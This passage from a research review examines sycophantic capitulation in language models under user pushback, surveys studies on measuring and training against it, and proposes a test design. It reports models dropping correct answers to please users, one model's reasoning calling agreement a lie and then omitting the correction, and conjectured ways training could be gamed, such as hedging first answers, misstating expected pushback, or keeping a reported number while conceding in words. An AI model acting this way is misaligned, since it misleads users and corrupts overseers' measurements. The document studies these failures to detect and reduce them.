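| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 51% | 97% | 41% | 62% |
| DeepSeek V4 Pro | 50% | 92% | 30% | 55% |
| Claude Sonnet 5 | 42% | 74% | 9% | 21% |
| GPT-5.6 Terra | 25% | 65% | 0% | 20% |

The false-fact figures include 2% to 8% of questions on which the model failed to give the correct answer even before any pushback.

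The correct position on each of these questions is known and the user is always wrong, so the percentages are weak evidence of how often a model would give way unreasonably on a contested question like Japan's surrender. They do suggest that a five-turn test could miss a lot of capitulation.

A collapse rate can rise without any gradual erosion, because each conversation ends at the first collapse and so the rate can never fall. If a model had a 1% chance of a stray lapse at each of the 24 turns after the first, 21% of conversations would end in collapse. GPT-5.6 Terra's rate on stereotypes, 20%, is close to that. Errors by the judge add up in the same way, and a human annotator disagreed with the judge on 12% of sampled turns. Gemini 3.1 Pro collapsed on 93% of the false facts within ten turns, which is far too often for such stray lapses to explain. On contested questions, a researcher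 can avoid the problem by averaging credences at fixed turns across all conversations, including those in which the model has already given way.

Some of the models' written reasoning supports the view that they were giving in. When one user insisted that traffic lights detect cars by weight, DeepSeek V4 Pro correctly explained that the sensors detect metal, but gave in at the twelfth turn. In its reasoning, the model called agreement a lie and planned a correction, but it left the correction out of its reply. Tang and colleagues found the correct position in the reasoning in 50% to 89% of the collapses they analysed, depending on the model. They also found that models weakened their position in 44.3% of the turns in which the user made an emotional appeal, the highest rate of any tactic, even though a user's feelings are not evidence about facts such as how traffic lights work.

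### Probabilities after every challenge

In *Toward a Graded Measure of Belief Stability in Large Language Models*, Dies, Fitelson and Eliassi-Rad (2026) asked 12 open models whether statements about cities, medicines and word meanings were true. They then challenged each answer three times, with the challenges in random order, and after each one measured the probability the model assigned to its original answer.

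Dies and colleagues tested whether some beliefs are more fragile than others that look equally strong. They used the models' internal activity to estimate how probable a belief remained when combined with other statements the model didn't reject. A belief's stability is the share of those statements that leave its probability above a threshold. Among beliefs with similar initial probabilities, the less stable ones moved more under challenge in 30 of 36 combinations of model and subject. But the median differences were only 1 to 3 points, and the confidence interval included zero in 24 of the 36 combinations.

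Movement here means the average size of the three changes, regardless of direction. A model that flip-flops from 90% to 70%, back to 90% and down to 70% again has a movement of 20 points per step, and so does one that steadily gives way, from 90% to 70%, 50% and 30%. If the researchers kept the signs of the changes, they could use the recorded probabilities to tell these two patterns apart and to calculate both average drift and excess movement.

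### Which conditions the studies meet

None of the five studies asked the model how likely it thought pushback was, so none can apply the branch equation. Their other controls differ.

| Study | User's side balanced | Arguments matched in quality | What it recorded | Comparison without pushback |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nogueira and colleagues | Yes | No | Verdicts | An undecided user, who still presses for a view |
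| Hong and colleagues | No | One objection without an argument | Sides taken | None |
| Geng and colleagues | In reading, not in debates | No | Answers and a 0–100 agreement scale | Reading, but on other questions |
| Tang and colleagues | No | No | Strength of position, 0–4 | None |
| Dies and colleagues | No | Three challenges in random order | Probabilities | None |

The study with the best control of the user's side recorded no probabilities, and the one with probabilities used no contested questions.

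### A test that would meet them

The following design comes from the conditions above, not from a published study, although some of its parts have precedents. For a single claim, the researcher would take these steps.

1. Ask for the model's credence in 25 fresh conversations. In each, also ask how likely the next user is to call the figure too high, call it too low, agree with it or say nothing about it.
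2. Choose one typical answer and start every later conversation from it. Tell the model that each of the four kinds of user is equally likely, and pick one at random.
3. Have a user who disagrees announce a side before giving any reasons. Ask for the model's credence at this point.
4. Have that user give five arguments, one per turn, drawn at random from a pool that the prompt describes. Ask for the credence again.
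5. In separate conversations, have a user with no opinion pass on one argument from each side, in an order decided by a coin toss.
6. Repeat the disagreeing conversations with a stranger as the source of both the opinion and the arguments, the control that *BASIL* uses.

Testers should run each kind of conversation about 100 times and ask the model for its credence the same number of times in every conversation, including those in which the user says nothing about the answer.

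Alnasser and colleagues have already used a fixed starting answer, applying different challenges to the same first reply. To match the arguments for strength, the researcher could ask people who don't know the purpose of the test to rate them side by side, outside any conversation, and keep pairs with equal ratings. The arguments should also be equally long. *Personalization Increases Affective Alignment but Has Role-Dependent Effects on Epistemic Independence* (2026) held its challengers to 150 to 200 words for this reason.

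No argument should mention a probability, because if a user says "it's more like 20%", the model may move toward the number and ignore the reasons. *Not One Belief* (2026) separated the effect of a user's disagreement from the effect of the answer the user proposed, and found that on short factual questions the proposed answer accounted for almost all of the total effect.

In this hypothetical example of the test, which uses invented numbers, the model starts out 60% confident that Japan would have surrendered before the end of 1945 without the atomic bombs.

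| User | Credence after the first message | Credence at the end |
|---|---|---|
| Says the figure is too high | 57% | 45% |
| Says the figure is too low | 63% | 74% |
| Agrees | 62% | 62% |
| Says nothing about it | 60% | 60% |

With equal weights, the final credences average 60.25%, so the model passes the branch equation test. It also passes when its own forecast supplies the weights. Suppose it gave the four users probabilities of 20%, 10%, 40% and 30% in the first step. The average is then 59.2%, and a researcher who ran only these two checks would find nothing wrong.

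After the user announces that the model's figure is too high, the model is at 57%, and it should expect to stay there on average whatever arguments it draws from the pool. Instead, it ends at 45%. When the user announces that the figure is too low, it rises from 63% to 74%. If individual answers have a standard deviation of 15 points, the difference between two averages of 100 conversations has a standard error of about 2 points, so noise can't account for shifts of 12 and 11 points. Repeated questioning can't account for them either, since the model stays at 60% when the user says nothing about the answer.

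The remaining conversations help explain the shifts. Suppose the credence falls from 57% to only 52% when a stranger is the source. Then 7 of the 12 points depend on the user being the one who disagrees. Suppose also that, with a user who has no opinion, the model ends at 62% when the supporting argument comes last and at 58% when the opposing argument does. Then the most recent argument shifts the credence by only 2 points in either direction, which is too little to explain the rest.

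To look for sycophantic drift, the researcher can extend the conversation to turn 25 with a larger pool of arguments. If the model's credence averages 45% at turn 5 and the model has been told that twenty more arguments from the same side are coming, the average should still be 45% at the end. A fall to 33% would be a further 12 points of foreseeable movement.

Cost is unlikely to be an obstacle. Nogueira and colleagues estimate that their 228 conversations cost between $15 and $46 per model. About two thirds of their total was spent on the simulated user, which a pool of prepared arguments would replace.

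The last step is to show the model its own record and rerun the disagreeing conversations. If it still answers 57% after the user announces a side and then falls to 45%, a lack of information about its past behavior no longer excuses the fall. If it instead drops straight to 46% at the announcement and stays there, the researcher would ask the likelihood questions, because the model has treated the announcement alone as evidence with a likelihood ratio of about 1.8.

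## What happens when models are trained to update more coherently

Once researchers can measure foreseeable drift, they can train a model to show less of it. The easiest way for training to achieve this is to produce a model that never changes its credence. If the model answers 70% at first and 70% whether or not the user pushes back, the branch equation holds for every value of q. The model shows no excess movement, and its slope in the Martingale Score of He and colleagues is zero. But it would also ignore relevant evidence, still answering 70% after a user pasted in newly discovered minutes in which the Japanese cabinet agreed to surrender that autumn.

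### Why a coherent model can still learn nothing

Conservation of expected evidence determines the average of a model's later credences but not their spread. Suppose a model gives a claim 50% and then reads a document that favours the right answer 80% of the time. The table shows four ways it could respond.

| Credence if the document opposes or supports the claim | Average credence | Expected squared error |
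|---|---|---|
| 50% or 50% | 50% | 0.25 |
| 35% or 65% | 50% | 0.18 |
| 20% or 80% | 50% | 0.16 |
| 5% or 95% | 50% | 0.18 |

All four satisfy the rule, but only the third gives the document its proper weight. A test for excess movement can't tell them apart, because the excess is always zero for a step that starts at exactly 50%. The likelihood questions might distinguish them. If a model rates the document as four times as likely to support the claim when the claim is true as when it is false, and then stays at 50%, its answers are inconsistent. But a model could avoid the inconsistency by rating every document as equally likely in both cases. To detect this, a researcher needs evidence whose strength doesn't depend on the model's own estimate, which usually means questions with an answer key.

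### What suppressing sycophancy costs

Training is an obvious place to intervene because capitulation seems to start there. In *Locating Sycophancy Across Training Stages in Open Language Models*, Yao, Parihar and colleagues (2026) measured 13 open models at different stages of training. Base models, which have learned only to predict text, rarely dropped an answer when a user objected, but every model with further training dropped answers under the same pressure. When the objection named an alternative, most of the further-trained models gave up firmly held answers as often as loosely held ones.

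One remedy is to train a model to give the same answer whether or not the user has suggested one. *Consistency Training Helps Stop Sycophancy and Jailbreaks* (2025) pairs each question with a version in which the user prefers a wrong option, and trains the model to respond to that version as it did to the original. The researchers measure how often the model picks a suggested answer on MMLU, an exam-style question set, and how accurate it is on the unmodified questions. Neither test includes a good reason for the model to change its mind, so a model that ignored any opinion or evidence its users offered about the answer could do well on both.

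Shapira and colleagues found signs that this danger is real. When they instructed models not to be sycophantic toward the user, without mentioning other sources, the models became less sycophantic but also less willing to accept answers from reliable sources. The two declines correlated at 0.87 across frontier models. In open models, they also removed a tiny set of weights that supported sycophancy. Scores on standard benchmarks changed little, but the models accepted fewer corrections from reliable sources.

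*Sycophancy Suppression Can Impair Rational Updating* (Ma, Zou and colleagues, 2026) measured both behaviours before and after training. When a model's first answer was right, the user said they thought a specific wrong answer was correct and asked, "Are you sure?" The yielding rate is the share of right answers the model then abandoned. When the first answer was wrong, the model received a reference note supporting the right one. The updating rate is the share of wrong answers it then corrected. In a second version of this test, the user presented the same note as their own opinion.

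The four models were Llama 3.1 8B, Llama 3.2 3B, Gemma 3 4B and Qwen3 8B. Their questions came from TruthfulQA, which covers common misconceptions; PopQA, which asks about people, places and works; EX-FEVER, which asks whether claims are true; and AQuA, which contains mathematical word problems. Before any training, Llama 3.1 yielded 70.5% of the time on average when a user doubted a right answer, and Qwen3 yielded 17.1% of the time. All four models corrected fewer answers when the note was presented as the user's opinion than when it was anonymous. Llama 3.1's updating rate fell from 60.7% to 53.9%, even though it often yielded to a user's doubt.

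Ma and colleagues trained the models on pairs of responses, with one response in each pair marked as better. In "anti-pressure" pairs, the better response kept a right answer under pushback, and in the other pairs it corrected a wrong answer after a note. Joint training used both kinds of pair. The table shows the changes for Llama 3.1 in percentage points, with the note presented neutrally.

| Questions | Yielding, anti-pressure | Updating, anti-pressure | Yielding, joint | Updating, joint |
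|---|---|---|---|---|
| TruthfulQA | −26.6 | +0.1 | −20.8 | +11.9 |
| PopQA | −41.9 | +9.6 | −46.9 | +13.5 |
| EX-FEVER | −32.9 | −53.7 | −26.4 | +0.9 |
| AQuA | −25.9 | −18.3 | +11.1 | +7.3 |

On EX-FEVER, Llama 3.1's first answer was right about 63% of the time before training, so anti-pressure training prevented roughly as many good corrections as bad concessions. EX-FEVER answers are only true or false, and the untrained model switched after 91% of objections and 80% of notes, so it apparently reversed itself after almost any reply. Training it not to reverse itself would therefore reduce both good corrections and bad concessions.

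Across all models and question sets, anti-pressure training reduced yielding in 12 of 16 cases, and in nine of those 12 at least one of the two updating rates fell. In the other four cases, all with Qwen3, the model yielded more after training. Joint training improved every measure in nine of the 16 cases and left a trade-off in seven. When Ma and colleagues trained the models only on the better responses, without the worse ones for comparison, joint training left a trade-off in six.

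These counts treat small changes like large ones. In Gemma's only trade-off under joint training, updating fell by half a point while yielding fell by 15.4 points. TruthfulQA had only 120 test questions, and a single question could change Llama 3.1's yielding rate by about 2 points. The losses on EX-FEVER are far too large to be noise of this kind, but the count of seven of 16 may understate how well joint training works.

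Ma and colleagues also looked for a cause inside the models. On TruthfulQA, between 32 and 45 of the 50 neurons that contributed most to yielding, depending on the model, were also among the 50 that contributed most to updating. The average changes in internal activity after an objection and after a note also pointed in similar directions. However, the researchers measured both changes against a conversation with no second message, so some of the similarity may come from receiving any reply at all. A neutral reply such as "thanks, go on" would be a useful control. When the researchers removed the shared part of the two directions and steered the models with what was left, the number of settings that improved updating without increasing yielding rose from 5 to 10 out of 36.

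Every note in the study supported the right answer, so a model that believed any text introduced as a reference note would have a perfect updating rate. Training on such notes could teach a model to do this. Including some misleading notes, and stating how often the notes had been accurate, would show whether the model had learned to weigh evidence or only to recognise its format.

### Whether deference disappears or moves

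In *BASIL*, Atwell and colleagues also trained a model toward the Bayesian standard they had used to score it, using two methods that don't require an answer key. The first, BayesSFT, takes answers to prompts that mention no opinion and selects the 200 closest to the standard from each of the three tasks. It then trains the model to give those same numbers whether the prompt includes no opinion, a stranger's opinion or the user's. The second, BayesDPO, shows the model two possible credences and marks the one closer to the standard as better.

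They tried both on Llama 3.2 1B, the model that had deferred most to users. The table gives the shifts in log-odds when they asked the model for a probability once.

| Version of the model | Stranger compared with nobody | User compared with stranger | User compared with nobody |
|---|---|---|---|
| Untrained | −0.042 | 1.163 | 1.161 |
| BayesSFT | 0.657 | 0.120 | 0.776 |
| BayesDPO | 0.294 | 0.408 | 0.696 |

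BayesSFT reduced the extra weight the model gave to the user's opinion, but most of that deference shifted to strangers. From a starting credence of 50%, a stranger's opinion now raised the model's credence to 66%, and the same opinion from the user raised it only about 3 points more. The combined effect of the user's opinion fell by a third, not by the 90% that the second column alone would suggest. When the researchers instead asked for each probability five times, the combined effect rose after BayesSFT, from 0.505 to 0.774.

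Giving the user's opinion the same weight as anyone else's is an improvement if the user knows no more than other people. But a shift of 0.657 means the model still treats a stranger's approval as evidence with a likelihood ratio of 1.9, which is a lot for someone it knows only by first name. The shift is also odd because the training targets were the same with and without the stranger. The model may have learned the task badly from 600 examples, or its answers without any opinion may have fallen while the others stayed the same. The differences between versions can't show which happened.

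BayesDPO did better, with the combined effect falling by 40% when the researchers asked once and by 32% when they asked five times. The remaining shift toward strangers, shown in the table, was not statistically significant. Both methods also brought the model's answers closer to the Bayesian standard. These results come from one very small model and need repeating on larger ones, but they show why a test of training should report the comparison with nobody as well as the one with a stranger.

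Both methods calculate the standard from answers the model gave before training. If they recalculated it during training, the model could improve its score by changing its likelihoods to fit whatever credence it gave.

### Rewarding answers that are surprisingly common

*Mitigating LLM sycophancy with RL-based fine-tuning* gets its training signal from disagreement among a model's own responses. It adapts the Bayesian Truth Serum, which the economist Dražen Prelec proposed in 2004 for surveys whose answers nobody can check. The model answers the same true-or-false question 64 times, always after the user has given an opinion. Each response also predicts what percentage of people would answer "true". The main part of the reward is

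information score = ln(share of responses giving this answer / predicted share)

where the predicted share is the geometric mean of the 64 predictions. A second part, the prediction score, rewards each prediction for being close to the group's actual answers. Training then makes the higher-scoring responses more likely.

An invented example shows how this can favour honesty without an answer key. Suppose the model's own belief leads it to answer "true" either 70% or 30% of the time, both cases are equally likely, and the model can't tell from a single response which case it is in. If it answers "true", it is probably in the first case, so it should predict that 0.7 × 70% + 0.3 × 30% = 58% of responses will be "true". If it answers "false", it should predict that 42% will be "true". In the first case, the predictions for "true" have a geometric mean of about 53%, below the actual 70%. Answering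 "true" therefore scores about +0.28 and answering "false" about −0.43, and these scores are reversed in the second case.

Responses that report the model's own belief give the more common answer 70% of the time and score 0.07 on average, while responses that repeat the user's opinion give it only half the time and score −0.07. The paper proves a general version of this result for large groups, averaged over many questions. On a single question, repeating the user's opinion can still score higher.

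The proof assumes that sycophancy affects the answer but not the underlying belief. If the user's statement changes the belief itself, a response can report that belief honestly and still be sycophantic, and the reward cannot detect this. Shapira and colleagues found that a private grader made little difference to models' answers, which suggests that this may happen often.

The method also depends on some responses disagreeing with the user. If all 64 repeat the user's opinion and predict that everyone will, they all score zero and the model learns nothing from the question. If most responses agree with the user, training can increase sycophancy. For example, when 45 of the 64 agree but the predictions are still at 50%, agreeing scores +0.34 and disagreeing scores −0.52. The researchers therefore expected sycophancy to rise until the predictions caught up with the actual rate of agreement.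 They saw such a rise in four of five training runs, though they can't rule out noise.

Before training, their main model, SmolLM3-3B, changed its answer 23% of the time on 100 test questions when a user gave an opinion. After training, it changed its answer 4% of the time, and its accuracy with the opinion present rose from 80% to 93%. Training on synthetic examples with an answer key reduced the rate to 1% with about one eightieth of the computation. Three of the four other small models showed no reduction on these questions with the ordinary prompt. All five models held their positions longer in multi-turn conversations, three of them significantly, but part of the benchmark used to measure this rewards any model that always gives the same answer.

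The theory doesn't fully explain the results either. Training on the prediction score alone reduced sycophancy almost as much as the full reward, even though that score doesn't depend on which answer a response gives. None of the tests included good evidence against the model's answer, so they can't show whether the training had the drawback that Ma and colleagues found.

Two runs ended with a model that never changed its answer in response to the user's opinion. In one, which used only the information score, SmolLM3-3B gave the same answer to every question. Under the prompt used in training, its sycophancy score improved by 24 points while its accuracy fell by 25. In the other, the automatic procedure selected a version of Phi-3 that answered identically with and without the user's opinion. The researchers noticed the problem because accuracy had fallen to about 50%, and they chose an earlier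 version by hand. Although the reward needed no answer key, they used one to detect this failure. Contested questions have no answer key, so a researcher could instead ask about each claim and its opposite, since a model that always answers "true" would agree with both.

### What a model could learn from a coherence score

No study has trained a model to satisfy the branch equation under pushback, so what follows is conjecture. The equation relates four of the model's own answers, so the model can satisfy it by changing any of them, and training rewards whichever change raises the score.

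A model trained to update more coherently could hedge its first answer, which would let it move further toward the user's view afterwards. With a 60% chance of pushback, a model that starts at 70% can coherently fall by 20 points on average, while one that starts at 50% can fall by 33. Hedging would make the first answers less accurate. If claims that a model would have given 90% are true 90% of the time, giving them 50% instead raises its expected squared error from 0.09 to 0.25. That loss could be measured only on questions with an answer key. A researcher could look for hedging by comparing first answers before and after training, on questions with and without an answer key.

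A model could also pass the test by adjusting its prediction of pushback. Suppose its credence falls from 70% to 50% when users object and rises to 80% when they don't. The average of the two outcomes is 70% if the chance of pushback is one third, so a model that had learned to predict "33%" would pass even if 80% of its users objected. To prevent this, the researcher can state the true frequency in the prompt or, as with the prediction score, reward the model for accurately predicting how often simulated users will object. The model's credence without pushback needs a similar check, because it could report an implausibly high figure for a situation that rarely occurs.

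The hardest failure to detect might be a reported probability that is no longer connected to the model's advice. A model could keep reporting 70% for Japan's surrender while telling the user, "You're right, they would almost certainly have fought on." The user would leave with the opposite impression even though the number never changed. *Lazy Agents Answer Against Their Own Beliefs* (2026) addresses a related mismatch in agents that gather evidence before they answer. Its reward scores both the agent's actions and its stated beliefs, using a simulator that can calculate the correct belief at every step.

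No simulator can do that for a contested question, but a researcher can compare the model's wording with the probability it states. A second model could read the reply with the stated probability removed and estimate the credence it conveys. If that estimate falls from 70% to 30% during the argument while the stated probability stays at 70%, training has changed the number the model reports but not its capitulation. The researcher could also ask the model to choose between two bets on the claim, or to write a one-sentence summary for someone who hasn't seen the conversation, and keep these questions out of training so that the model can't learn to answer them separately.
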